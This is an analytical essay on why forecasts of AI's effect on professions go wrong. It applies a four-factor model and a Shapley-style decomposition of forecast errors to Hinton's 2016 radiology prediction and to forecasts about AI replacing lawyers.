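# How ignorance of a field distorts forecasts of what AI will do to it

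## What a forecast of AI's effect on a field must get right

For years researchers, executives and journalists have predicted what AI would soon do to fields such as medicine, law and science. Many of those predictions have failed, perhaps mainly because the forecasters misjudged the field. The usual example is from 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists (the doctors who interpret medical images) because it was "completely obvious that within five years" AI would do better. Ten years later, the United States has a shortage of radiologists, and their average salary in 2025 was $571,000, according to Fortune (2026).

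In *Premature Autopsy*, the physician Robert Wachter asked the radiologist John Mongan why he still had a job. Mongan answered that the people making such predictions "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology." His explanation has some plausibility, since computer scientists currently dominate AI forecasting, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). But it needs checking, because we would expect someone inside the field to think this.

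### Capability and impact

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it. Impact is the change in a field's output, prices, jobs or results that follows from using AI. Forecasters easily go from claims about capability to claims about impact. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room when Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that we should stop training radiologists, argues that Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would perform the diagnostic task, but that his advice about training depended on many things outside that expertise.

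Economists often measure AI's capability with exposure scores, which rate how much of an occupation's work AI could do or speed up. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) describes exposure as "a statement about capability, not a measure of adoption", though readers tend to take the scores for predictions of job losses. *Who Delegates to AI?* (2026) cites Massenkoff and McCrory's comparison of such scores with people's actual use of language models. Even in the occupations with the highest scores, people used the models for only a small part of the work rated as exposed.

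### Four quantities

One impact that people often ask about is how many hours of human work a field will need. A simple version of the answer takes four quantities:

- c, the share of the relevant work that AI can do (for instance, the share of contract drafting);
- s, the share of the field's working hours that this work makes up;
- a, the share of the field's workplaces that use the AI;
- d, the growth in demand for the field's output, written as a fraction, so that 0.2 means 20% more.

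They combine like this:

H = (1 + d)(1 − c·s·a)

H is the number of human hours the field needs divided by the number it needed at the start, so 0.5 means half as many. Multiplying c by s gives the share of a workplace's hours that AI can take over. Some workplaces never use AI, so multiplying again by a gives the share it does take over across the whole field. Subtracting that share from 1 gives the human time per unit of output, relative to the start, and multiplying by 1 + d adjusts for the amount of output customers now want. Only c is a fact about AI. A mistake in s, a or d, which are facts about the field, is a field-side error, while a mistake about what AI will be able to do, or when, is an AI-side error.

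Economists already forecast by multiplying factors like these. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, Daron Acemoglu multiplies the fraction of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving per task, and gets a gain in total factor productivity (output from the same labour and capital) of at most 0.66% over ten years. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, in *Macroeconomic Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 Economies*, add adoption as a third factor. They project that by 2034, 30% of US firms will use AI in their core business if it spreads like electricity, and about 60% if it spreads like mobile phones. Because the factors are multiplied, the choice of historical comparison can by itself double the forecast gain.

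The formula is crude because it treats tasks as separable, and they often aren't. According to *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a score that treats tasks as independent will misidentify which jobs are at risk, because the sequence of tasks matters too. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) gives a mechanism in which the payoff from automating one step depends on whether neighbouring steps can join the same AI-run block, so the payoff arrives only once AI quality crosses a threshold. An AI that can do only alternate steps of a job may save almost nothing, since a person has to pick up the work each time. The time people spend checking the AI's output also has to be subtracted from c. The formula is still useful as bookkeeping, since a forecaster who uses it has to write down four guesses instead of one.

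### Finding where a forecast broke

Once the outcome is known, a forecaster can locate an error by replacing one wrong value with the true one, leaving the rest alone, and seeing how much of the miss disappears. In an invented example, a forecaster predicts how an AI that writes reports will affect surveyors. The forecaster expects the AI to do 80% of report-writing, believes that reports fill 75% of surveyors' hours, and assumes that every office will use the AI and that demand will stay flat. On those figures, every 100 hours of surveyors' work will shrink to 40. The AI actually does 20% of report-writing, reports fill only half the hours, half the offices use the AI, and demand grows by a fifth. The profession then needs 114 hours for every 100 it needed before, so the forecast missed by 74 hours.

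| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Hours forecast after correcting only this value | Part of the miss that disappears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c (what the AI can do) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 85 | 45 |
| s (share of hours) | 0.75 | 0.5 | 60 | 20 |
| a (share of offices) | 1 | 0.5 | 70 | 30 |
| d (growth in demand) | 0 | 0.2 | 48 | 8 |

The last column adds up to 103 hours, although the forecast was off by 74. The arithmetic is right, but the quantities multiply, so the effect of correcting one depends on the values of the others at the time. The number of offices using an AI matters much more if it can write 80% of the reports than if it can write 20%.

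Correcting the values one after another, and keeping each correction, does give parts that add up to 74 hours, but the size of each part depends on the order. Correcting c first attributes 45 hours to the AI-side error and 29 to the field. Correcting s, a and d first attributes 18 hours to the AI side and 56 to the field, so the order determines which error looks larger.

Banks have the same problem when a loss forecast is wrong and regulators want to know which component caused the error. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) illustrates it with a sales forecast. A model predicts sales of $32, from 16 units at $2 each, but actual sales are $10, from 10 units at $1 each. Correcting the price first attributes $16 of the $22 gap to price and $6 to volume, while correcting the volume first attributes $10 to price and $12 to volume. The split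 changes because part of the gap exists only when both guesses are wrong, and the procedure assigns all of that part to whichever component the analyst corrects first. The paper's remedy is to average each component's share over every possible order, a rule from game theory called the Shapley value.

For the surveyors, with s, a and d treated as one block, the average of the two orders attributes 31.5 hours to the AI side and 42.5 to the field side. That makes the field's share 57%, but the two orders disagree too sharply for this figure to be reliable. A verdict is solid if it holds in both orders. If it changes with the order, the sensible conclusion is that both errors distorted the forecast a lot. In real cases nobody knows the four values to two decimal places, and often one can only ask whether correcting one side alone would have brought the forecast close to the truth. Sometimes a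 correction makes the forecast worse, because two mistakes had been cancelling out.

### Quantities that move together

A deeper problem, which averaging doesn't fix, is that replacing c while holding a fixed assumes the two are independent. They aren't, because people don't adopt poor tools. Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists this dependence among the main obstacles to predicting AI's effect on work. Firms deploy AI where they expect the highest returns, so adoption depends partly on capability. It also depends partly on the labour market, since a shortage of workers can push firms to invest in AI. Forecasts that treat adoption as a separate, given input are therefore less reliable.

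In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, a later paper on comparing two runs of a bank's forecasting system, Mei and Lin (2026) advise analysts to combine inputs that depend on each other into one, because some mixtures of old and new values describe nothing that could happen. A forecast would arguably contain such a mixture if it paired an AI that can write 80% of surveyors' reports with the adoption rate of one that can write 20%.

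Combining c and a can change the verdict. Suppose the only reason half the surveyors' offices did not use the AI was that it wrote bad reports. Then the shortfall in adoption follows from the shortfall in capability, and c and a both belong on the AI side. Together they account for 52.5 of the 74 hours if the analyst corrects them first and 42 if last, a majority either way. But if the offices did not use the AI because their insurers would not cover reports written by one, a stays with the field. So when a real forecast has overestimated adoption, the analyst needs to find out why workplaces did not use the AI, which cannot be determined from the figure for a alone.

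Technology also affects demand by changing prices. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, gives the example of cotton textiles, where output per hour of labour rose nearly thirtyfold over the nineteenth century. A forecast that assumed flat demand would have had the industry losing almost all its workers. But cheaper cloth found new uses and buyers, consumption rose a hundredfold, and the industry needed more than three times as many hours of labour. Bessen's general rule, for a competitive industry where people's incomes stay the same, is that jobs grow if a 1% fall in price raises sales by more than 1%, and shrink if it raises them by less. He estimates that cotton moved from the first case to the second once people had most of the cloth they wanted. American producers of broadwoven textiles had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, though foreign trade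 explains some of that decline. Even a weaver who knew the field well in 1820 might not have foreseen any of this.

A conditional forecast predicts an outcome on the assumption that something else has happened, such as AI reaching a stated capability. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, wrote three descriptions of how far AI might have come by 2030 and asked people to predict the American economy under each. They told respondents that the descriptions covered capabilities and not adoption, and that an ability counted only if an AI system could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a human. The median economist expected annual growth of 2.5% around 2050 overall, and 3.5% if AI progress turned out to be rapid. Because respondents assume the same capabilities under each description, any remaining disagreement must be about something else, mostly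 how the economy responds. The drawback is that only forecasts for the description closest to what happens can be scored.

### Who is forecasting

A field expert works in or studies the field being forecast. An AI expert builds or studies AI systems. A generalist is a forecaster with no special training in either, and a superforecaster is a generalist with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts. The term "superforecaster" is fairly strict. Most of the superforecasters in a survey by Karger and colleagues had finished in the top 2% for accuracy in some year of a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services, and the rest had done very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The other terms are looser. Of the survey's 52 AI experts, 25 were policy researchers, and its economists were field experts only in the sense that the field is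 the whole economy.

Mongan is both a radiologist and an AI expert. This makes his judgment good evidence against the 2016 forecast, but hard to use in comparing the two groups, because nobody can tell which expertise it came from.

If a forecast was wrong about s, a or d, the forecaster misjudged the field. The hypothesis also requires that a field expert would have done better. A lawyer knows how lawyers spend the day, and so probably knows s. It is much less clear that a lawyer knows how demand for legal work would respond to a lower price, or can judge next year's AI. Testing this requires field experts and outsiders to forecast the same thing and have their forecasts scored.

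### What "mainly" means, and the rival explanations

The claim that forecasts fail mainly because forecasters get the field wrong can mean that this causes most of the failures or most of the total error. If seven of ten forecasts miss by 10 percentage points each because the forecaster got the field wrong, and the other three miss by 40 points each because the forecaster got AI wrong, then mistakes about the field explain most of the failures but only 70 of the 190 points of error. The number of failures matters more to someone who wants to know how a typical forecast goes wrong, while the size of the error matters more to someone about to close a training programme because of a forecast.

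Three other explanations could account for mistaken forecasts of AI's effect on a field. The simplest is that forecasters misjudge AI itself, expecting it too soon or too late, so knowing the field would have helped very little. Another is that forecasters are overconfident about everything. The Irish Times (2024) reported on a study of 16,559 economic forecasts made since 1968, which found that experts were 53% confident of being right but were correct 23% of the time. Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the New York Fed, also reports that professional forecasters misjudge their own likely errors when they look more than a year ahead. The third is that forecasters are rewarded for bold claims with attention and sometimes investment, so their public forecasts may differ from what they would bet on.

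## Radiology and the mistake of taking one task for the whole job

Hinton made his remark about radiologists at a 2016 conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to the podcast Data Skeptic. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff and hasn't yet looked down. People who quote his five-year forecast often leave out his next words, which The New Republic prints: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

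Hinton's remark contains a forecast of what AI would be able to do, a claim that there were enough radiologists, and advice to stop training more. The advice follows only if the forecast and the claim are both right. Gans remembers finding the argument compelling at the time. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage with Hinton, and neither objected.

### How Hinton changed his account

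In 2023 Hinton pushed back his forecast, expecting deep learning (the method of training large neural networks on examples) to match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported a 2025 email in which he said that he had spoken too broadly. He had been thinking only of image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction. This only partly defends his original advice, because an AI that analyses images is a reason to stop training radiologists only if analysing images is most of what they do.

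Hinton addressed that gap in a June interview with Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He said he "didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do". He had based his idea of the job on one former student, who had a medical degree and did a physics doctorate with him. The student was not fond of people, so he found a job where he only interpreted scans. Hinton also said he had missed that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that doctors order more scans when they become cheaper and faster.

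Hinton blames his own ignorance of the field, and his account is better evidence than Mongan's remark because he is not defending his own profession. But he gave it ten years later, after many people had told him what he got wrong, and his memory of the occasion is shaky. He recalls a lecture at a hospital, while Gans, who was there, recalls him on stage with Sutton and Bengio.

### What happened to radiologists

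The number of American radiologists in practice rose 12%, from 34,328 in 2010 to 38,306 in 2022, according to a count by Yale researchers reported in AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The population grew too, so the number per 100,000 people only rose from 11.1 to 11.5. The American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body, reports growth of 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the economist Christoph Herpfer's lower figure of about 10% over the last ten years. Some employers grew much faster, such as the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital system based in Minnesota, where the radiology staff had grown 55% by 2025, to more than 400.

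Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9% more than the year before. Pay for physicians as a whole rose about 3%, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology among top specialties for pay, compensation growth*. In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job postings for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. The shortage may be less severe than these figures suggest. A June report in Radiology Business' *Best of the Week* (2026) found that it was real, but smaller and more local than people had believed. Some of it is also due to more radiologists leaving rather than to demand for scans, since the share who leave the workforce each year rose from 1.1% in 2014 to 2.5% in 2022.

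Training programmes ignored Hinton's advice. According to AuntMinnie (2026), they offered 1,129 places in diagnostic radiology in 2022, 1,208 in 2025 and 1,239 in 2026, and filled about 98% of the 2026 places. Including interventional radiology, in which doctors use imaging to guide procedures, there were 1,478 places in 2026, 5% more than the year before (Radiology Business, *News Alert*, 2026). However, the association of radiology programme directors, APDR, found that the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology had fallen by 15.5% since 2023.

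Some medical students did avoid radiology because of the predictions. Wachter says that in 2020 graduates of American medical schools filled only 41% of radiology residency places, because students thought the career too risky, and that the number choosing it nearly doubled by 2024. A radiology resident writing in the New Republic knows a few people who chose other careers because of the predictions. Hinton's forecast may therefore have slightly worsened the shortage that people now use as evidence against it. The effect was probably small, since graduates of foreign medical schools can also take the places.

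### Why radiologists kept their jobs

Deena Mousa, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives the fullest account of the causes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (September 2025). The table sorts the causes she documents by the quantity each one affects.

| Cause | Quantity | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Most models detect one finding each | c | AI |
| Models lose accuracy at new hospitals | c | AI |
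| Reading images takes about 36% of working time | s | Field |
| About 48% of radiologists use AI at all | a | Field, though poor tools also deter people |
| Regulators demand more of AI that works alone | a | Field, though the AI's weaknesses are one reason |
| Insurers won't cover diagnoses made by AI alone | a | Field |
| Faster scanning leads to more scans | d | Field |

Hinton's forecast of what AI could do came true almost at once for a single finding. In 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But a radiologist looks for everything that might be wrong with the patient, and would need dozens of such models to cover a day's work. Models for stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer make up about 60% of those on the market, but scans for these diseases are only a minority of American scans. Wachter describes a demonstration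 in which an AI found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, in a bone its makers had not trained it on.

Accuracy can also fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model reads scans from a hospital whose data its makers did not use. Hospitals have different scanners and record data differently. Of the models whose makers reported the number of test sites in 2024, 38% were tested at only one. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding, because staples leave bright streaks on the image.

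Reading scans is also a smaller part of the job than outsiders suppose. A 2012 study of staff radiologists in three hospitals found that they spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans patients needed. The sample was small, and a reader commenting on Mousa's article pointed out that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. Hinton's former student had that sort of job. Hinton's picture was accurate for some radiologists, but he applied it to all of them.

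The 48% comes from a 2024 estimate. Medical Brief's *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input* (2025) cites an American College of Radiology survey in which about two-thirds of radiology departments used AI, roughly double the share in 2019. Both figures probably overstate *a*, since a department that uses AI for one kind of scan counts as a user.

Rules and insurance explain why most of this software assists doctors rather than replacing them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a licensed physician to read the scan when an AI only assists. If an AI works alone, its maker must prove that it will reject scans it can't handle, such as blurry ones. The FDA's approvals are as narrow as the models, so a company needs one for detecting blood clots in the lungs and another for pneumonia. Each can cost more than $1 million, according to Wachter. Medicare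 and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, pay only if a physician makes the final reading. Many malpractice insurers exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, and one policy is labelled "Absolute AI Exclusion".

Demand for scans had already grown unexpectedly once, after hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Doctors got results sooner and ordered more scans, and between 2000 and 2008 the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%. This evidence was already available in 2016.

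The forecasters could also have looked at what happened to an earlier generation of image-reading software. The FDA approved computer-aided detection for mammograms (X-rays of the breast) in 1998, after good results in trials, and by 2010 doctors were using it on about 74% of American mammograms. Researchers who studied 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies without finding more cancers. In a 2004 trial, specialists who had the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without it caught 68%. Many of those with prompts seem to have taken the absence of one as a sign that the film was clean.

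Mousa doesn't list this among the reasons AI failed to replace radiologists, but it matters for forecasting. A radiologist in 2016 would probably have known that good test results had once been followed by poor clinical results. An AI expert could have answered, correctly, that deep learning was a much better technology than the software of the 1990s.

### Working the formula

Hinton didn't give figures for the four quantities, so these starting values are an interpretation. Telling people to stop training radiologists makes sense if AI can read every scan (c = 1), reading is the whole job (s = 1), every hospital uses the AI (a = 1) and demand is flat (d = 0). The field then needs no human hours.

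The corrected values of s and a are Mousa's 36% and 48%. Nobody has measured c, so 0.2 is a guess based on how few findings the models cover. For d, Quiroz-Gutierrez cites the Journal of the American College of Radiology, which reported that radiologists' caseloads grew 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

| | c | s | a | d | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the AI side corrected | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
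| Only the field side corrected | 1 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 1.03 |
| Everything corrected | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 1.21 |

Even if Hinton had been right about AI's abilities, knowing the field would have led him to forecast about as much work for radiologists as before. Had he known no more about the field but realised that AI would manage only a fifth of the reading, he would have forecast a fifth less work. Either correction would have removed the case for closing the training programmes.

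The figure of 0.25 for d is uncertain. It covers only seven of the ten years, and it isn't clear whether caseloads grew by 25% in total or per radiologist. If it was per radiologist, and there were 10% more radiologists, total demand grew by about 37%, and H comes to 1.33 after all corrections. Part of the growth comes from an ageing population and wider insurance coverage, which AI didn't cause, but d counts growth from any source.

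A result of 1.21 is consistent with the 10% to 17% rise in the number of radiologists and the shortages employers still report. This is only weak confirmation, because one input is a guess and several others are rough.

How much of the miss comes from the AI side and how much from the field side depends on which we correct first. The forecast missed by about 121 hours for every 100 that the field needed at the start. If we correct the AI side (c) first, it accounts for 80 of those hours and the field side for 41. If we correct the field side first, it accounts for 103 and the AI side for 17. Averaged over the two orders, the field side accounts for about 60% of the miss.

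Much of that 60% depends on why half of radiologists weren't using AI. The table attributes this to the field. If the reason was instead that the tools weren't much help, c and a have to be corrected together. That gives an H of 0.90, while correcting only s and d gives 0.80. The AI side then accounts for slightly more than half of the average.

There is evidence for both reasons. Saurabh Jha, a radiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, compares today's tools to a backseat driver who keeps pointing out hazards. Curtis Langlotz, a Stanford radiologist, thinks some tools have been adopted more slowly because radiologists have to follow up on false alarms. In a 2025 survey, only 19% of those who had started using AI in radiology reported a high degree of success. As for the other reason, no improvement in the tools would by itself persuade Medicare to pay for a scan that no doctor has read.

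The result also depends heavily on the 36% figure. For a radiologist who works remotely and spends, say, 90% of the day reading scans, correcting only Hinton's assumptions about the field gives 0.71 instead of 1.03. His mistake about the field was therefore smaller for that kind of work, and an AI that read as well as he expected would have cut the work by almost a third.

### Whether knowing the field would have helped

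Some doctors made bad forecasts about radiology too, even though they knew more about the field than most people. In 2016 the physicians Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel predicted in the New England Journal of Medicine that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work. In 2017 Emanuel said that radiologists would soon be out of a job, according to Medical Brief. Emanuel is an oncologist, and oncologists depend on scans every day. But they mostly see the radiologist's report and not the work behind it, so even a doctor may know little about how a colleague in another specialty spends the day.

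Radiologists made better forecasts, at least by their own account. Matthew Callstrom, who chairs radiology at the Mayo Clinic, told Lohr that his department didn't expect AI to replace them in 2016, because "we knew how hard it is". He said this nine years later, but the department's actions support him. It set up a group in 2016 to assess the threat, decided to use AI to improve its own work, and now has an AI team of 40 people. Knowable Magazine reports that Langlotz was rebutting Hinton nearly a decade ago by arguing that radiologists who use AI will replace those who don't.

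This is weaker evidence than it seems. Radiologists have an interest in believing that their jobs are safe, and many would presumably have said the same if Hinton had been right. Some of the New Republic author's fellow trainees do share Hinton's view, and plan to take the highest-paying jobs they can find and save while the work lasts.

The cautious forecast that is hardest to put down to self-interest came from economists. Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb discussed Hinton's statement in their book *Prediction Machines*. They listed five roles that would remain for people in medical imaging, at least in the short and medium term:

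- choosing which image to take;
- using live images during procedures;
- interpreting what the machine produces;
- training machines on new technologies;
- overriding the machine, perhaps because of information it doesn't have.

They added that radiologists would have a future only if they, and not some other specialists, were best placed to fill these roles. Gans had found Hinton persuasive in person, and says the difference was that "we actually researched what radiologists do". Gans is judging his own work, and the passage gives no numbers or dates that could have turned out wrong. Still, these outsiders to medicine got closer to the outcome than an eminent doctor did. It seems to have helped that they studied the tasks that make up the job, which an outsider can do.

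Knowing the field would also have helped with c, even though c is a quantity about AI. To say when an AI will read scans as well as a radiologist, a forecaster has to know what reading a scan involves. Mongan says the people making the predictions were writing programs to tell whether a picture showed a dog or a sailboat, and thought radiology was the same thing with medical pictures. Wachter gives an example from the early 1980s, when a faint smudge on a chest X-ray could mean a deadly AIDS-related pneumonia in a young gay man and nothing in a straight man of 50. Radiologists also compare each scan with older ones, sometimes taken years earlier on a different kind of machine. So part of Hinton's AI-side error may have come from not knowing radiology, and splitting the errors into sides understates how much a field expert could have told him.

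But ignorance of radiology explains only part of the error. Models lose accuracy on data from new sources, which is a machine learning problem and so was within Hinton's own expertise.

### Whether the forecast was only early

Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on a few tricky ones. Wachter suspects that the country will need fewer radiologists, or the same number reading far more scans, but only over several decades. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, went further in 2026, saying, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment."

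Rishi Seth, a radiologist at Rad AI, which sells AI tools to radiologists, replied to Katz in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*. He has a stake in hospitals keeping radiologists, just as Katz has a stake in making hospitals cheaper. Seth argues that a complex scan requires judging dozens of organ systems at once, which today's tools can't do, and that nobody knows who would be responsible for an autonomous AI's mistakes. He also thinks replacing radiologists would save little, because their salaries are less than 1% of hospitals' operating costs. Yet he considers it "highly likely" that AI will become able to interpret scans alone, so he and Katz disagree mainly about when that will happen.

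They also have different scans in mind. Supporters of replacement point to screening mammograms, where the software has to answer one question about one kind of image and the evidence for AI is strong. In a Swedish trial with about 80,000 women, either two radiologists read each mammogram, or an AI read it first and sent only suspicious ones to two radiologists. By Wachter's account, the AI group found 20% more cancers, although Medical Brief calls the detection rates similar. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. That saving depends on the Swedish practice of having two people read every mammogram, so an AI that replaces the second reader saves no time where only one radiologist reads each scan.

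Langlotz argues that people will remain useful even when AI is better on average. He imagines an AI that finds 95% of the nodules in a lung scan, while radiologists find 90%. The radiologist will still catch some of the 5% that the AI misses, because people and machines make different mistakes. But adding a radiologist helps only if the radiologist can tell when the AI is wrong. Knowable describes a study in which even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing an incorrect AI prediction. If radiologists mostly defer to the AI, a hospital gains little by paying for both.

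Suppose that AI becomes able to do all the reading (c = 1) and every hospital uses it (a = 1), while s stays at 0.36 and demand grows by 25%. The formula then gives H = 0.80, so there would be a fifth less work and still plenty of radiologists. Demand would have to grow by 56% to offset the loss completely, and scans per insured patient grew by slightly more than that between 2000 and 2008. For Hinton to be merely early and the profession to empty eventually, AI or other doctors would also have to take over much of the advising, supervising and teaching.

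Even a fall of a fifth would matter to someone choosing a career now, because supply is growing. The American College of Radiology projects that there will be 21% more radiologists by 2055 if they keep leaving the profession at the current rate, and that demand for scans will rise by between 17% (MRI) and 25% (CT). If AI did all the reading by then, and cheaper scans didn't push demand above the projection, the United States would have about 50% more radiologists than it needed. So Hinton's advice could turn out better for students who start training in the next few years than for those who heard it in 2016.

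Hinton's forecast still failed. He gave it five years, or perhaps ten, and both dates have passed. As the New Republic author complains, a forecaster can always update such a prediction after it fails. In the 2026 interview Hinton gave no new date, and when asked whether there would be fewer radiologists or more, he said he didn't know for sure.

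## Law and the rules, liability and fees that forecasts left out

Lawyers work mostly with text, so long before language models existed, people predicted that software would replace them. Unlike Hinton, several of these forecasters knew the field well. Richard Susskind, a British legal scholar with a doctorate in law and computers, wrote *The End of Lawyers?* and then *Tomorrow's Lawyers* (2013). In *The Future of the Professions* (2015), he and his son Daniel, an economist, predicted that "increasingly capable machines" would take over many of the tasks of lawyers and other professionals, but gave no date. In the same year the legal entrepreneur Paul Lippe and the law professor Daniel Martin Katz went further, writing that once full AI had improved the websites that sell legal documents, nobody would need lawyers except expensive specialists at large firms.

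Journalists made similar predictions about a narrower task. In March 2011 John Markoff reported in the New York Times that software was replacing lawyers in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over documents the other requests. The headline was "Armies of Expensive Lawyers, Replaced by Cheaper Software". That September, Slate's *Will Robots Steal Your Job?* (2011) included the line "Software could kill lawyers."

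In the best-known forecast, published in March 2023, Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could automate 44% of legal work in the United States, second only to office administration at 46%. They used a database that describes occupations by 39 work activities, and judged that AI could do 13 of them. The database grades the difficulty of each activity from 1 to 7, and they assumed that AI could manage up to grade 4. For checking compliance with rules, grade 4 is evaluating a complicated insurance claim, while grade 6 is ruling on a complicated motion in court.

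The 44% is therefore an exposure score, equivalent to c multiplied by s, and leaves out adoption and demand. For the whole economy, the Goldman economists assumed that the gains would take ten years to arrive, starting when about half of businesses had adopted the technology. The electric motor and the personal computer took about 20 years to reach that point.

Newspapers dropped these conditions. 3 Geeks and a Law Blog (2023) collected the coverage and found that the 44% had become a share of legal tasks in one outlet, of legal positions in another and of legal work in a third. Goldman's economists were partly responsible for the confusion, because they labelled law a field where replacement was likely. In August 2025 the bank published a new estimate of the jobs at risk, from which Artificial Lawyer's *Updated, Around 17% of Legal Jobs At AI Risk* (2025) calculated that 228,000 legal jobs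 were in danger. The article got 17% by dividing that number by the number of American lawyers. The legal sector also employs paralegals and secretaries, so the true share is probably lower.

### What has happened to legal jobs and fees

American legal employment rose by 2,400 jobs in October 2026 to a record high, according to Law360's *US Legal Sector Jobs Reached Record High In October*. It had grown by 5,100 in June, the biggest monthly rise in more than two years.

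New graduates have also done well. Kit Yona reports in *Go BigLaw or Go Home* that 92.8% of the Americans who finished law school in 2025 found jobs, and nearly a quarter went to firms with more than 250 lawyers. The employment rate was the second-highest on record, behind 93.4% for the class of 2024. The median starting salary in private practice, for jobs that require admission to the bar, was $156,875. According to *Jobs & JDs Employment for the Class of 2025* (2026), the annual survey by NALP, the association that tracks law graduates' careers, there were over 2,700 fewer jobs than the year before, but the class had shrunk by slightly more. Some of the lost jobs were due to sharp cuts in federal hiring, which had nothing to do with AI. James Leipold points out in *The Job Market for New Law Grads* that the number of jobs requiring the bar exam was the highest ever.

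Large firms usually choose their recruits about two years before they start work, so these figures partly reflect decisions made in 2023. More recent reports are less reassuring. The Australian firm MinterEllison admitted in May 2026 that AI was reducing its graduate intake, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026). In September LawFuel reported that large firms were cutting junior lawyers while hiring engineers, and that the firm Cooley was recruiting for 14 technology posts. The Global Recruiter's *AI Reduces Entry-Level Legal Hiring* (2026) describes an analysis, apparently of the British market, which found that paralegal vacancies had fallen by more than 60% since 2023 while the number of solicitors kept growing. Vacancies can fall for many reasons, and a firm may prefer to blame AI rather than weak business. But if AI were reducing legal work, the effect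 would probably appear first in junior jobs.

Fees haven't fallen either. The median partner at a large American firm charged $1,050 an hour in 2024, up 5.1% in a year, and some charged more than $2,300.

### What lawyers' invoices showed

Unlike most forecasters, Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an economist, looked up how lawyers spend their time. For *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2017), they obtained invoices that law firms had sent to corporate clients between 2012 and early 2015, totalling $2.31 billion for 2014 alone. Each entry carried one of 114 standard billing codes, which they grouped into 13 tasks. They then spent 18 months interviewing computer scientists, legal software developers and practising lawyers, and rated how strongly software would affect each task over roughly the next decade.

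They converted the ratings into hours by assigning each one a percentage. They assumed software would replace 85% of lawyers' time on document review, a figure they set high so as not to understate the effect. The 19% for moderate effects came from a study of a bank that had automated searches for information, and the 5% for light effects came from a study of electronic medical records. The table shows the calculation for firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

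| Tasks | Share of billed hours | Assumed saving | Hours saved per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document review for lawsuits and investigations | 4.1% | 85% | 3.5 |
| Legal analysis and strategy, drafting contracts and similar documents, due diligence, research, case administration | 39.7% | 19% | 7.5 |
| Legal writing, court work, advising clients, investigating facts, negotiation, other communication, document management | 56.0% | 5% | 2.8 |
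| Total | 99.8% | | 13.8 |

Remus and Levy report a total fall in lawyers' hours of 13%, rather than the 13.8% that their published shares give, perhaps because they applied the percentages to the 2014 invoices only. They thought law firms would take about five years to adopt the software, so hours would fall by 2.5% a year if the amount of legal work stayed the same. Levy later told the journalist Pat Murphy that the figure was about 2% a year.

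Document review, the task in the 2011 headline, filled only 4.1% of billed hours at these firms, and 8.5% among lawyers in their first two years. Software that did all of it perfectly would have saved only that share of hours. Legal analysis and strategy account for more of the predicted saving because they fill more than a quarter of the hours, although software would save only a small percentage of that time. Levy told the New York Times, in a remark that Harvard Medical School reprinted, that people wrongly assume that if software can do one piece of the work, "the rest of the job is toast".

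One reason for the low share is that law firms, under pressure from clients, had been sending document review to cheaper contract lawyers and to firms abroad for about a decade. Michael Dorf (2011), a law professor, made this objection in *Robots Versus Aliens* within weeks of the New York Times article. Because of this outsourcing, the invoices leave out many of the people whose jobs the software threatened most. Remus and Levy asked about these workers and were told that software had replaced contract lawyers on some reviews, but that the volume of documents had grown enough to keep the number of contract lawyers up.

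The invoices also cover almost no work for ordinary people and none by solo practitioners, who make up about 40% of American lawyers. Lawyers have some discretion in choosing codes. One interviewee explained that clients dislike paying for research, so firms record it as something else. Research accounts for only 0.5% of the recorded hours.

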